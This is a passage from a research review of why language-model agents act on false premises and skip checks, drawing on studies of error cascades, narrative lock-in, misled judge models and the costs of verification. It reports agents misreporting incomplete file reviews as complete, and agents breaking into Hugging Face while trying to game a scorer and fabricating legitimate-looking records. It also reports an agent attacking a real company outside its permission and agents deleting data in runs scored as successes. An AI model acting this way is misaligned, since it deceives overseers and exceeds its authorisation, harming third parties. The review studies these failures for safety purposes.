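| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
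| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and standard of success at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Environment check | Tests beliefs against the environment before the agent acts | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | Stops a run that is making no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Record of sources | Rejects stored claims that have no source | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Has a person inspect the work | 33% | 0 runs |
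| Action rules | Block actions that break a policy | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | Compare results with a known standard | 21% | 8 runs |
| Coordination rules | Govern messages and handovers between agents | 19% | 4 runs |

A control that acts long after a fault occurs may save time, but the task can still fail. In the Alex Turner run, a stall rule could have cut short the 81 replies, but it would not have identified the error. A judge that read the conversation header could have pointed out that the message had gone to Mike Chen.

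The percentages are opinions about finished runs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and the same model identified the faults and chose the remedies. The 74% for independent judges adds little to the finding that most runs contained unused evidence. It holds only if the judge would have recognised that evidence, and the monitor and judges in the other experiments often failed to do so.

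Software engineers often handle errors by restoring a program to an earlier saved state. Restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would probably have repeated it. A retry that starts from the same false premise is likely to repeat the fault too.

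### How a claim spreads through a team

Agents working in a team can correct each other, but one agent's guess can also become a premise for all the others. In 10 of the 59 CaptainAgent runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the manager gave its group a garbled version of the task or a different task. The other agents never saw the real question, so they would have answered the wrong one even if they had made no mistakes.

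An error cascade is a chain in which one wrong premise or output produces further errors in later steps or other agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model cascades in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on a false claim. In each round, an agent that doesn't rely on it may pick it up from any agent whose messages it reads, with probability β for each one that does. An agent that already relies on the claim drops it with probability δ. The probability in the next round is

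sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · [1 − Π (1 − β · sⱼ)]

where the product runs over all the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

While few agents rely on the claim, the product is simple to approximate. In a team of n agents who all read each other's messages, the expected number that rely on the claim is multiplied each round by about

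1 − δ + β · (n − 1)

With five agents, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, this is 1.5, so the claim spreads. If δ rises to 0.9, the result falls to 0.9 and the claim dies out. For other networks, Xie and colleagues replace n − 1 with ρ, a number calculated from the pattern of connections. For a hub that exchanges messages with four other agents, ρ is 2. They expect a claim to spread at first if β · ρ is greater than δ.

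This rule works poorly for a one-way chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next. It describes whether a claim multiplies by circulating, and ρ is 0 in a one-way chain, so the rule never predicts growth. But a claim can do damage by passing down the chain once. If it passes from one agent to the next with a probability of 0.92, it still has a 72% chance of reaching the fifth agent.

Xie and colleagues fitted the full model closely to the spread of a random codeword in teams of five agents. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and the fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025. The experiment is a fair test of how text spreads through a team, but it provides little evidence about how well agents correct a claim they have reason to doubt.

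A more realistic test used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's standing instructions and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six widely used frameworks for building agent teams, the notice reached every agent, and in the sixth it reached 89% of agents on average. The teams had only three or four members, but they included reviewers whose job was to find mistakes. In chains, the notice spread from one agent to the next, while a central agent passed it to all the others at once. In teams with a shared conversation, it spread within three messages.

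In teams with a central agent, errors spread much further when they started with that agent. In the LangGraph framework, an error that started with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of them on average. In CrewAI, another framework, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A worker's error has to get past the central agent before it can affect other agents.

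These results come from conditions that favoured the false notice. Developers intend agents to follow their standing instructions, and it is unclear whether any agent could have found out that the notice was outdated. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message, it seldom affected the team's final product. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework on multi-step mathematics problems, where the claim affected the final product in 46.7% of runs. The claim's position and content both changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authority, but it shows that agents do not pass on every falsehood they read.

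Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim becomes harder to correct as other work comes to depend on it. This is plausible, since a late correction may require changing the design as well as the claim, but their measurement doesn't test it. They counted the rounds of contaminated work before a correction at steps 2, 4 and 6, and found 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. That number would rise with delay even if every correction worked instantly.

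### When teams correct errors

In other settings, errors shrink as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent saw the original request and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the facts supported less. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

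Part of this drop may come from differences between the models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third in the main experiment, so the last agent may have been the most careful writer. In a further comparison that changed the order, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 wrote last, well below the 0.418 it averaged when it wrote first. Reading the other agents' work therefore seems to have helped.

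Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims they received from the previous agent, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. Another 21.3% remained as false as before, and 7.3% got worse. Agents also removed or distorted some true claims, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues describe tests with longer chains and deliberately planted errors but report no results from them.

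The two sets of results are compatible if agents can correct only claims they can judge independently. All three models had probably learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent could recognise an earlier agent's mistake. Nothing in a model's training would reveal that a notice about one project's data source was out of date. A reviewer who reads the same notice as everyone else adds little, just as a copied report adds little to the original.

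Agents can make this worse by misreporting their own checks. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Another agent that accepts such a claim inherits a premise that looks verified, so it has less reason to check the files itself.

Teams of agents also make errors that can't be traced to a single early mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Most of the problems lay in how the agents corrected errors and reached agreement, and many emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some groups converged too early or suppressed a correct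 answer that only a minority had given. In those groups, the correct answer was already present in the first round.

Less communication between agents isn't always better. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested what happens when messages between agents go missing or change on the way. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks under such faults, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. In a flat team, evidence that failed to arrive by one route could arrive by another. Yet in the experiments with the outdated notice, teams with a shared conversation were among the fastest to adopt it. More connections spread both true and false information, so their value depends on whether the agents can tell the two apart.

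### Effects outside the run

A wrong premise can still have effects after the run ends if the agent has acted on it in the outside world. The evaluation group METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 after organising much of their work around a false belief about how they were graded.

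Agents can also do damage in runs that count as successes. Rahman and colleagues found that some agents deleted data or corrupted systems in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. Scoring only the final result will miss this damage, and so will studying only failed runs.

Some of this damage comes from what agents assume when they get no reply. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder took silence to mean success. An agent that sends a payment and gets no reply may assume the opposite and send it again, although the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, strong models repeated an action that was still in progress, or that they had received twice, in 56–74% of cases. Attaching a unique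 label to each request, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Correcting the agent's belief does not undo such actions. If someone had restored the agent in the Alex Turner run to an earlier state, it could have searched the directory and found the right colleague, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

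## Is a preference for coherent stories the cause?

In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, some agents kept trying to fix the wrong problem, perhaps because their diagnosis made a coherent story. The same could be true of the agent that waited for Alex Turner. But a preference for coherent stories is an appealing explanation whether or not it is true, so it needs testing against other explanations.

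As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Agents produce coherent accounts of their situation.
2. An account's coherence makes agents accept it, even when the evidence for it is no stronger.
3. Accepting an account stops agents from checking it.
4. The account then survives evidence that contradicts it.

Nearly any explanation of these failures allows for agents that write coherent accounts and keep wrong ones. The distinctive claim is that coherence wins acceptance when the evidence is equal. A causal connection between two events can be a good reason to believe in both, so a preference for coherent accounts is a bias only if it goes beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose an agent meets an account S in two forms, one of which hangs together better, and the evidence E makes S equally probable in both. The hypothesis requires that

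P(agent accepts S | E, more coherent form) > P(agent accepts S | E, less coherent form)

Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors judged the same testimony differently when it was presented in a different order. A similar effect in agents would explain their behavior only if it also changed what they check.

### Narrative lock-in

*Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this failure "narrative lock-in", an agent's tendency to mistake "a fluent, self-consistent, causally closed explanation" for ground truth about its task. The false account becomes part of the agent's working state, and the agent then uses it to interpret evidence, make plans and choose actions. Corrections from users, reviews by critic modules and prompts to reflect often fail because they may start from the same false premise.

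The researchers designed experiments to trigger lock-in across eight kinds of task and four models. They also built Nexus, a system that supervises an agent from outside. One part logs what the agent does, another keeps a structured record of its environment, and a third compares the agent's claims with the evidence and intervenes when they don't match. Preliminary results indicate that lock-in is reproducible and measurable, and that agents recover better from false states with Nexus.

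Reliably triggering the pattern does not show that coherence causes it. An agent might keep an account because it wrote the account itself, or because nobody challenged it early on. Nexus can't show the cause either, because comparing claims with a log would expose a false premise whatever the agent's reason for holding it. To isolate the effect of coherence, researchers would need to compare coherent accounts with less coherent ones that have equally good evidence.

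An AI-assisted essay in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions (2026) describes a similar idea, the "Mitty effect", named after James Thurber's daydreamer Walter Mitty. A small but real cue prompts a person or agent to imagine a rich story, and they then mistake details from the story for evidence. The main example is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They had read a paper about their benchmark and inferred that a "causal" scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a correct answer unless they had obtained it in the intended way. The real scorer made no such check, but agents that had already seen an illicit answer called themselves "poisoned", and large groups worked on producing records that looked legitimate.

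The case fits the hypothesis in that the agents turned a guess into a detailed theory and then did a great deal of work based on it. But the original guess had some evidence behind it, since a benchmark's own paper is a sensible place to look for how it scores answers. The agents also spent part of their work trying to understand the scorer, so the theory seems to have guided their investigation rather than ended it. The record of what they believed may also be unreliable, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warned that these would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent they were reading about.

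The essay proposes changing what an agent writes about its situation, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether it inspects different files or uses its tools differently. If replacing the agent's account with "working on it" makes no difference, the account has no effect on its behaviour. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on conversations, replacing models' replies with "Acknowledged". Average scores barely changed, although single replies sometimes mattered. Such a test shows whether the words matter, but to learn whether their coherence matters, researchers would have to replace a coherent account with an equally informative but disjointed one.

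### How coherent accounts arise

Language models tend to write coherent text because coherent continuations are more probable than incoherent ones. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, measured this with 25 pairs of short stories and six open models. The two stories in a pair are almost identical, but one includes a detail that a later sentence contradicts. In one of them, Mary is a vegetarian and then orders a cheeseburger. The researchers calculated the perplexity of the later sentence, which is high when a model finds the text unlikely. For a sentence of n tokens,

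perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ))

Every model gave the sentence a higher perplexity in the incoherent story. Similarly, an agent that has written that it is waiting for a colleague is more likely to write something that fits this than something that contradicts it.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for their own behaviour. It argues that a system optimised for plausibility will systematically produce coherent explanations with no connection to the real causes. The argument applies less well to agents than to chatbots without tools, because tool results can connect an agent's account to the world. It applies best to what an agent adds to connect one result to the next.

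*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a security exercise at Anthropic in which an agent running on Claude added such a link. The agent concluded that a real company was part of the exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that the agent had permission to attack the company.

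It is less clear that models have storytelling mechanisms that produce false statements. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, searched three small models for features that respond more strongly the more a text resembles a narrative. In each model, they found a set that made up less than 1% of its features. Disabling these features harmed prediction most on highly narrative texts, and it made the text generated by the two larger models less like a story. If models invent facts to complete stories, disabling the features should also make them favour true statements over false ones, but results on hallucination and confabulation benchmarks were mixed. Still, resembling a narrative is a broader property than being coherent, and a feature that helps a model follow a story may also help it understand evidence.

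### True fragments and false conclusions

Hu and colleagues also tested whether true statements could lead models to conclusions the statements did not establish. Their method, Generative Montage, used an AI system to select and arrange truthful material that suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. They applied it to 1,090 rumours from six news events. One of the resulting feeds placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the beginning of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the feed did not give the order of the deaths.

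Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest, at 42.4%. The group's earlier paper, *Lying with Truths* (2026), calls this "narrative overfitting" because models connect the fragments into a false causal story. Asking two small models to reason step by step made them accept slightly more rumours.

A high acceptance rate does not show how much of the effect comes from the story. When Hu and colleagues left out the step that arranged the posts in sequence, acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours fell only from 77.0% to 69.7%. When they replaced the whole procedure with a single prompt, acceptance fell to 26.8%, but this changed the selection and wording of the material as well as its order. The models may also have accepted some rumours because their training data covered the events. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false.

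Another experiment suggests a larger role for coherence. For six models, the researchers identified the post in each feed that most raised the model's belief in a rumour when the model read it alone. Deleting that post made the model stop accepting the rumour in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when a random post was deleted. But adding the same post to ordinary reports about the same event did not consistently raise belief. Its influence therefore depended on the posts around it, as it would if models judged how well the posts fit together.

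Readers also use good evidence by judging how the pieces fit together. In artificial scenarios where the fragments did establish the conclusion, the three models tested accepted it 96–100% of the time, and their responses to individual fragments varied in much the same way as with misleading feeds. With the rumours, the models mistakenly treated a connection that would explain the facts as one that the facts had established.

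### When an explanation makes an answer acceptable

The closest test of whether coherence matters when the evidence is equal comes from a study of models that grade other models. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They changed the accompanying explanation but kept the image and the answer the same. The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

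| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An explanation made the models readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a model rejects, C the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. Then

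ability to discriminate = z(W) − z(C)

threshold for accepting = ½ · [z(W) + z(C)]

Calculated from the average rates in the table, the threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while discrimination hardly changes (0.54 to 0.61). Cai and colleagues also analyzed each model separately and found a clear average shift in the threshold but no clear change in discrimination.

Adding an explanation mostly made the models more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. An explanation contains claims about the image, and a claim from another observer is some evidence. But if the models had used these claims as evidence of what was true, they should have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even when a model had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer 36–39% of the time, compared with 10%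 for an explanation that said nothing about the question.

An explanation had to support an answer to make the models less likely to reject it. Fluency alone wasn't enough, which narrows the hypothesis. Empty explanations made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to, although it was presumably as fluent as the others. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical the text was didn't correlate with how much it reduced the rejection of wrong answers.

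This is good evidence that a plausible reason makes models accept more than they should. It is weaker evidence about stories, since a justification such as "the blue bar is taller than the red one" has no characters or sequence of events. Some newer models also resisted the effect. Explanations hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold. They made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling answers apart, although it was misled on a separate set of questions.

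### Poor judges of stories

If coherence makes models accept an account, they should respond differently to coherent and incoherent accounts. When de Langis and colleagues asked six models to rate the coherence of stories from 1 to 7, most gave coherent and incoherent stories similar ratings. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Models that reasoned before answering were still unreliable.

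The models represented the contradictions internally. A simple classifier that read their hidden states at the contradictory sentence could identify the incoherent story about 80% of the time. When it read the hidden states at the end of the story, it did much worse, and for the smaller models it was close to chance. Little of the information about the contradiction reached the final rating.

This evidence counts against the idea that agents consciously compare accounts and choose the more coherent one, or do anything equivalent. A preference for coherence could still act through token probabilities, because the models assigned lower probabilities to the contradictory sentences. The models were also small or old, and agents built on stronger ones may judge stories better.

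The models were more sensitive to an event that didn't suit its setting, such as wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than to a character who acted against an established trait. Human readers show no such difference. A model can recognise the first case from general knowledge of restaurants, but has to keep track of what the story said about the character to recognise the second. GPT-4o's readiness to accept plausible falsehoods about politicians fits the same pattern. The apparent preference for coherent stories may therefore be a preference for things that usually happen.

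A preference for coherent stories can't be the only reason that models act when they should hold back. In Aggarwal's experiment, panels of market figures made some models much more likely to forecast, even though the panels were lists of indicators and contained no story.

### From acceptance to checking

Most of these experiments record only what a model concludes, so they can't show whether it checks less once it accepts a premise. Failed runs suggest that an agent can accept a premise and still keep checking. In 28% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could not change the outcome. The agent that built a substitute for the shared folder checked the substitute's access rights and found them correct, while still assuming that the false premise was true.

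Commitment could reduce checking by raising confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how much of the variation in models' confidence is associated with correctness and how much with the decision to answer instead of abstaining. On a set of factual questions, the decision accounted for 13.3% of the variation in GPT-4o's verbal confidence ratings that remained after other effects were removed, while correctness accounted for 0.9%. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.1% and 0.2%. An agent that used its stated confidence to decide whether to check would seldom check what it had decided to assert.

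The direction of cause is uncertain, because a model may answer because it is already confident. The results also differed for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 when confidence was derived from token probabilities, as it was then more closely related to correctness than to the decision. Either way, this link between commitment and confidence doesn't require a coherent story.

In some runs, agents met contrary evidence and carried on, which supports the claim that accounts survive contradiction. But a coherent account should be equally attractive whoever wrote it, and authorship seems to matter. The attachment that Kumaran and colleagues measured disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a related effect with 78 moral dilemmas and eight models. They assigned each model a position it had not chosen and described it as the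 model's own earlier answer, the user's or another AI's. Models adopted the same position more often when the prompt called it their own, although the effect was weaker in newer models.

Neither experiment rules out an additional effect of coherence, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers and a choice between two latitudes has little narrative content. But both show that a model can stick to an answer for a reason unrelated to the answer's coherence.

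### The rival explanations

A model's conditioning on its own output directly explains authorship effects. It also explains why an agent might repeat a pointless status message fifty times, which a preference for coherent stories doesn't easily explain. Sycophancy explains why agents accept users' false premises, but the agent that wrote its web pages in the wrong folder had nobody to please. Missing knowledge explains some failures of both kinds, since a model that doesn't know what an error message means can't recognise it as contrary evidence. But it can't explain why the model in Okcu and colleagues' maze correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it.

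Another explanation is that training rewards answers over admissions of ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, points to tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. The model should therefore guess however unsure it is. The paper proposes that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering pays on average when

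p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which is true exactly when p > t

With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

Later work finds similar problems in training. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, notes that a reward for correctness alone treats hesitant and confident errors the same. The model it examined gave many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident, and tries to encourage abstention by rewarding it according to confidence.

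These incentives fit the behaviour of agents that went ahead with impossible tasks, where stopping was the right response. They fit less well with agents skipping a check that would have led to success. If a check raises an agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, a reward for correct results favours making it. Training would discourage such checks only if they used up a scarce resource, such as a limited number of steps, or if they rarely helped. Checks could rarely help if most training tasks came with accurate descriptions and working tools. An agent trained on such tasks would have little reason to learn that a premise might be false.

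Agents may also lack a habit of looking for evidence that could prove them wrong. The standard test comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who in 1960 told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", while the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Proposing 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes" under either rule:

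P(yes | guess is right) / P(yes | real rule is broader) = 1/1 = 1

The answers leave the odds unchanged, however many such triples the person tries. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake at once, because the guess predicts "no" and the answer would be "yes".

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts this task to language models and counts how often they propose triples that contradict their current guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses similar games and adds a qualification from the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha: testing cases that fit a guess can refute it if the guess is too broad. If the real rule were "even numbers below 100 that go up by two", proposing 200, 202, 204 would get a "no". So looking for confirming cases isn't always bad reasoning, but it won't show an agent that its guess is too narrow.

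If an agent suspects that the payment module caused a crash and searches only that module's logs, it will probably find some errors there whether or not the module was the cause. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents rarely tested a hypothesis in several independent ways, although some of the tasks may not have needed it.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, trace the problem to training data. They argue that scientific papers mostly report successes and leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas, so a model can't learn from them when to give up a hypothesis. This is probably overstated for agents in general, because bug reports and programming forums are full of failed attempts, and reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own. N. M. Anoop Krishnan co-wrote both this paper and the study by Ríos-García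 and colleagues, so their agreement is not fully independent.

The explanations make different predictions about what would change an agent's behaviour.

| Explanation | Prediction | Main difficulty so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for coherent stories | Agents check less when the same facts form a better story, whoever tells it | Number panels also prompt commitment, and authorship matters |
| Conditioning on own output | Agents reconsider more when their earlier statements are hidden or attributed to someone else | Removing replies changes little on average |
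| Sycophancy | Agents check the user's claims less than the same claims from an unnamed source | Agents also commit to premises that no user suggested |
| Rewards for answering | Agents hold back more after training that penalises confident errors | Rewards for correct results should also favour useful checks |
| Missing knowledge | Agents stop relying on the premise once they have the relevant fact or skill | Agents sometimes state the relevant fact and act against it |
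| No habit of seeking refutation | Agents avoid tests that could refute a premise, even one that makes a poor story | Many successful runs do recover from errors |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run. An agent could adopt a premise because it sounds plausible, keep it because its own words fill the context, and fail to run the decisive test because training never made such tests worthwhile. The experiments best support the idea that models accept claims too readily when given a plausible reason. They give much less support to the idea that the reason has to form a story, and almost none yet to the idea that a better story leads an agent to check less.

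### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same evidence in story order and in scrambled order, then measuring how often they check the cause before acting. Suppose an agent has to repair a shop's payment system. It receives twelve true records, each with a date and time. The records suggest that Tuesday's update broke the system, but an expired certificate could also explain them. Running one command would show which was the cause. The researchers would make the update the cause in 70% of the scenarios, and nothing in the records would show which ones. Before running the command, an agent should therefore assign a probability of 0.7 to the update being the cause, whichever order the records are in.

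One group of agents would read the records in chronological order, with causes before effects, and another would read them in random order. Every record is dated, so the order adds no information about the fault. The main measure would be how often an agent runs the command before acting on a diagnosis.

A scrambled list is also harder to follow, and agents might check more because they are confused. A third group should therefore read the records grouped by source, for example all the server's records and then all the shop's. This is tidy without being a story, much like the witness order in the jury experiment. The effect of the story would be

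story effect = share that check (grouped by source) − share that check (story order)

A positive value would mean that agents check less when they read a story. If only the scrambled group differed, difficulty would be the better explanation. Detecting a fall in the checking rate from 50% to 40% by the usual statistical standards would take about 385 independent runs in each group. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, so the experiment would also need many different scenarios.

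Existing results suggest the answer will vary between models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied the order of the text separately from the order of the events. Text order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 13.8 and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. GPT-6 Sol instead followed the time of the events almost perfectly. The models were choosing between two answers rather than deciding whether to check, and neither order was designed to make a better story.

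The amount of text has to be equal because, in the same study, adding irrelevant material reduced the effect of order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts as either continuous prose or an organised record. The form had little effect on how much weight three models gave to a source's past reliability, but it did increase the weight the two larger models gave to whether reports came from separate evidence.

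A model can keep track of what it has read even when the text is scrambled. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling a detective novel in blocks of four sentences did not significantly change how well two Llama models remembered which of two passages came first. But remembering the order of passages is easier than diagnosing a fault, so the payment experiment should include a few questions about the records to test whether every group understood them.

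The experiment could also test the closest rival explanation, that agents commit to a premise because it appears in their own output. Each agent would start with a short diagnosis blaming the update, which the prompt attributes either to that agent or to another model. If coherence is the cause, story order should reduce checking under both attributions, but if the agent's own output is the cause, attribution should affect checking in every order. Researchers should ask for the agent's confidence only in separate runs, because asking might prompt a check the agent would not otherwise make.

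A second version could add detail to the diagnosis. One group of agents would read that the update caused the fault, and another that the update caused it because a developer had rushed the work to meet a deadline. The prompt would label both as guesses, so the deadline would not count as new evidence. The longer account can't be more probable than the shorter one, so if agents checked less after reading it, a correct estimate of the probabilities could not explain the difference. If neither the order nor the added detail changed how often agents checked, the hypothesis would lose support for its claim that a good story leads them to skip checks.

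## Ways to make agents check, and what checking costs

Developers can make agents check more without knowing why agents skip checks. They can tell an agent to look for evidence against its plan, have another model review its work, or make it wait for a person's answer. But every check takes time, and some lead the agent to replace a right action with a wrong one.

### When a check is worth making

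Suppose an agent is about to spend 200 minutes repairing a payment module that it believes caused a crash. Reading the log that would settle the question takes one minute. The earlier inequality for when to check assumed that the check would reveal the truth in time. To drop that assumption, let p now be the chance that the premise is false and d the chance that the check reveals this in time. With L for the loss avoided and c for the cost of the check, as before, checking pays on average when

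p · d · L > c

If p is 0.05 and d is 0.8, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes on average and costs 1.

It is rational for an agent to leave some premises unchecked, even though one will occasionally turn out to be false. If only one premise in a thousand were false, the same check would take a minute and save about ten seconds on average. An agent that relied on 100 of these premises would spend 100 minutes checking them to save 16.

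The chance d falls during a run because the agent keeps building on the premise. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured a similar decline in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed information from a task's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. In one set of short tasks with an unclear goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded 80% of the time with complete instructions and 40% of the time when they never supplied the information.

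The table shows what share of this gap agents recovered when they learned the goal partway through. The last column uses that share as a rough value of d in the payment example.

| When the agent learned the goal | Success | Share of the gap recovered | Average saving from the one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 30% | 50% | 25% | 2.5 minutes |
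| 50% | 44% | 10% | 1 minute |
| 70% | 39% | None | None |

A check made halfway through the task would only break even. The figures come from just 18 combinations of task and model. The tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" usually meant the first action.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with an upper bound. If C is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information, then

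value of the information now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. In software repairs it often can, and the decline there was much gentler. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% when they never learned it. A late check therefore helps more when the work is easy to revise.

### How a weak checker does harm

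Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise. A checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other questions raises 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. About 70% of its flags are wrong, because sound questions far outnumber those with false premises.

False alarms add a term to the inequality. If f is the chance that the check flags a true premise and H is the harm that follows, checking pays when

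p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · H

With a 10% false alarm rate, the one-minute check on the payment module loses more time than it saves, on average, once a false alarm wastes more than about 74 minutes. An agent might lose that much time by abandoning a correct diagnosis and starting on another.

In August 2026, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* reported this problem in systems that check a question's presuppositions before answering. None of the fact-checking models accepted more than 42% of true presuppositions about cancer. Most rejected over 90% of the false ones, but largely because they rejected whatever they couldn't prove.

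Gemini 3 Flash did better on general knowledge with web search, where it accepted 76% of true presuppositions and rejected 94% of false ones. But the researchers found false presuppositions in only 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots. At these rates, over 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, the model would correctly flag about 122 false presuppositions and raise about 206 false alarms.

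When the researchers weighted their results by this 13%, answering directly scored best overall, although it rarely corrected a false presupposition. The scoring somewhat favours that method because, on questions without one, it measured whether the model wrongly tried to correct the user, not whether the rest of the answer was right.

### What the checker shares with the agent

A check can't expose a false premise if it relies on that same premise, as when the agent without its shared folder checked the substitute's access rights. The independent judge that Wang and colleagues' annotator favoured avoids this problem by using evidence beyond the agent's own account, as does the outside supervisor Nexus. Other methods are less independent of the agent.

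| Method | Failure it addresses | What the checker shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Slips that the model is able to recognise | The model and usually its earlier text |
| Review by another model | Errors that the first model overlooks | The work under review and any common gaps in knowledge |
| Seeking evidence against an action | Acting on a premise that the environment would refute | The model and its context, but not the new evidence |
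| Tracking rival hypotheses | Settling on one explanation and failing to revise it | The model and whatever all the hypotheses assume |
| Checks at every step | Errors that later steps would build on | Little if the check reads the environment, much if it reads the agent's account |
| Asking the user | An unclear goal or missing information | Any false premise that came from the user |

### Asking a model to correct itself

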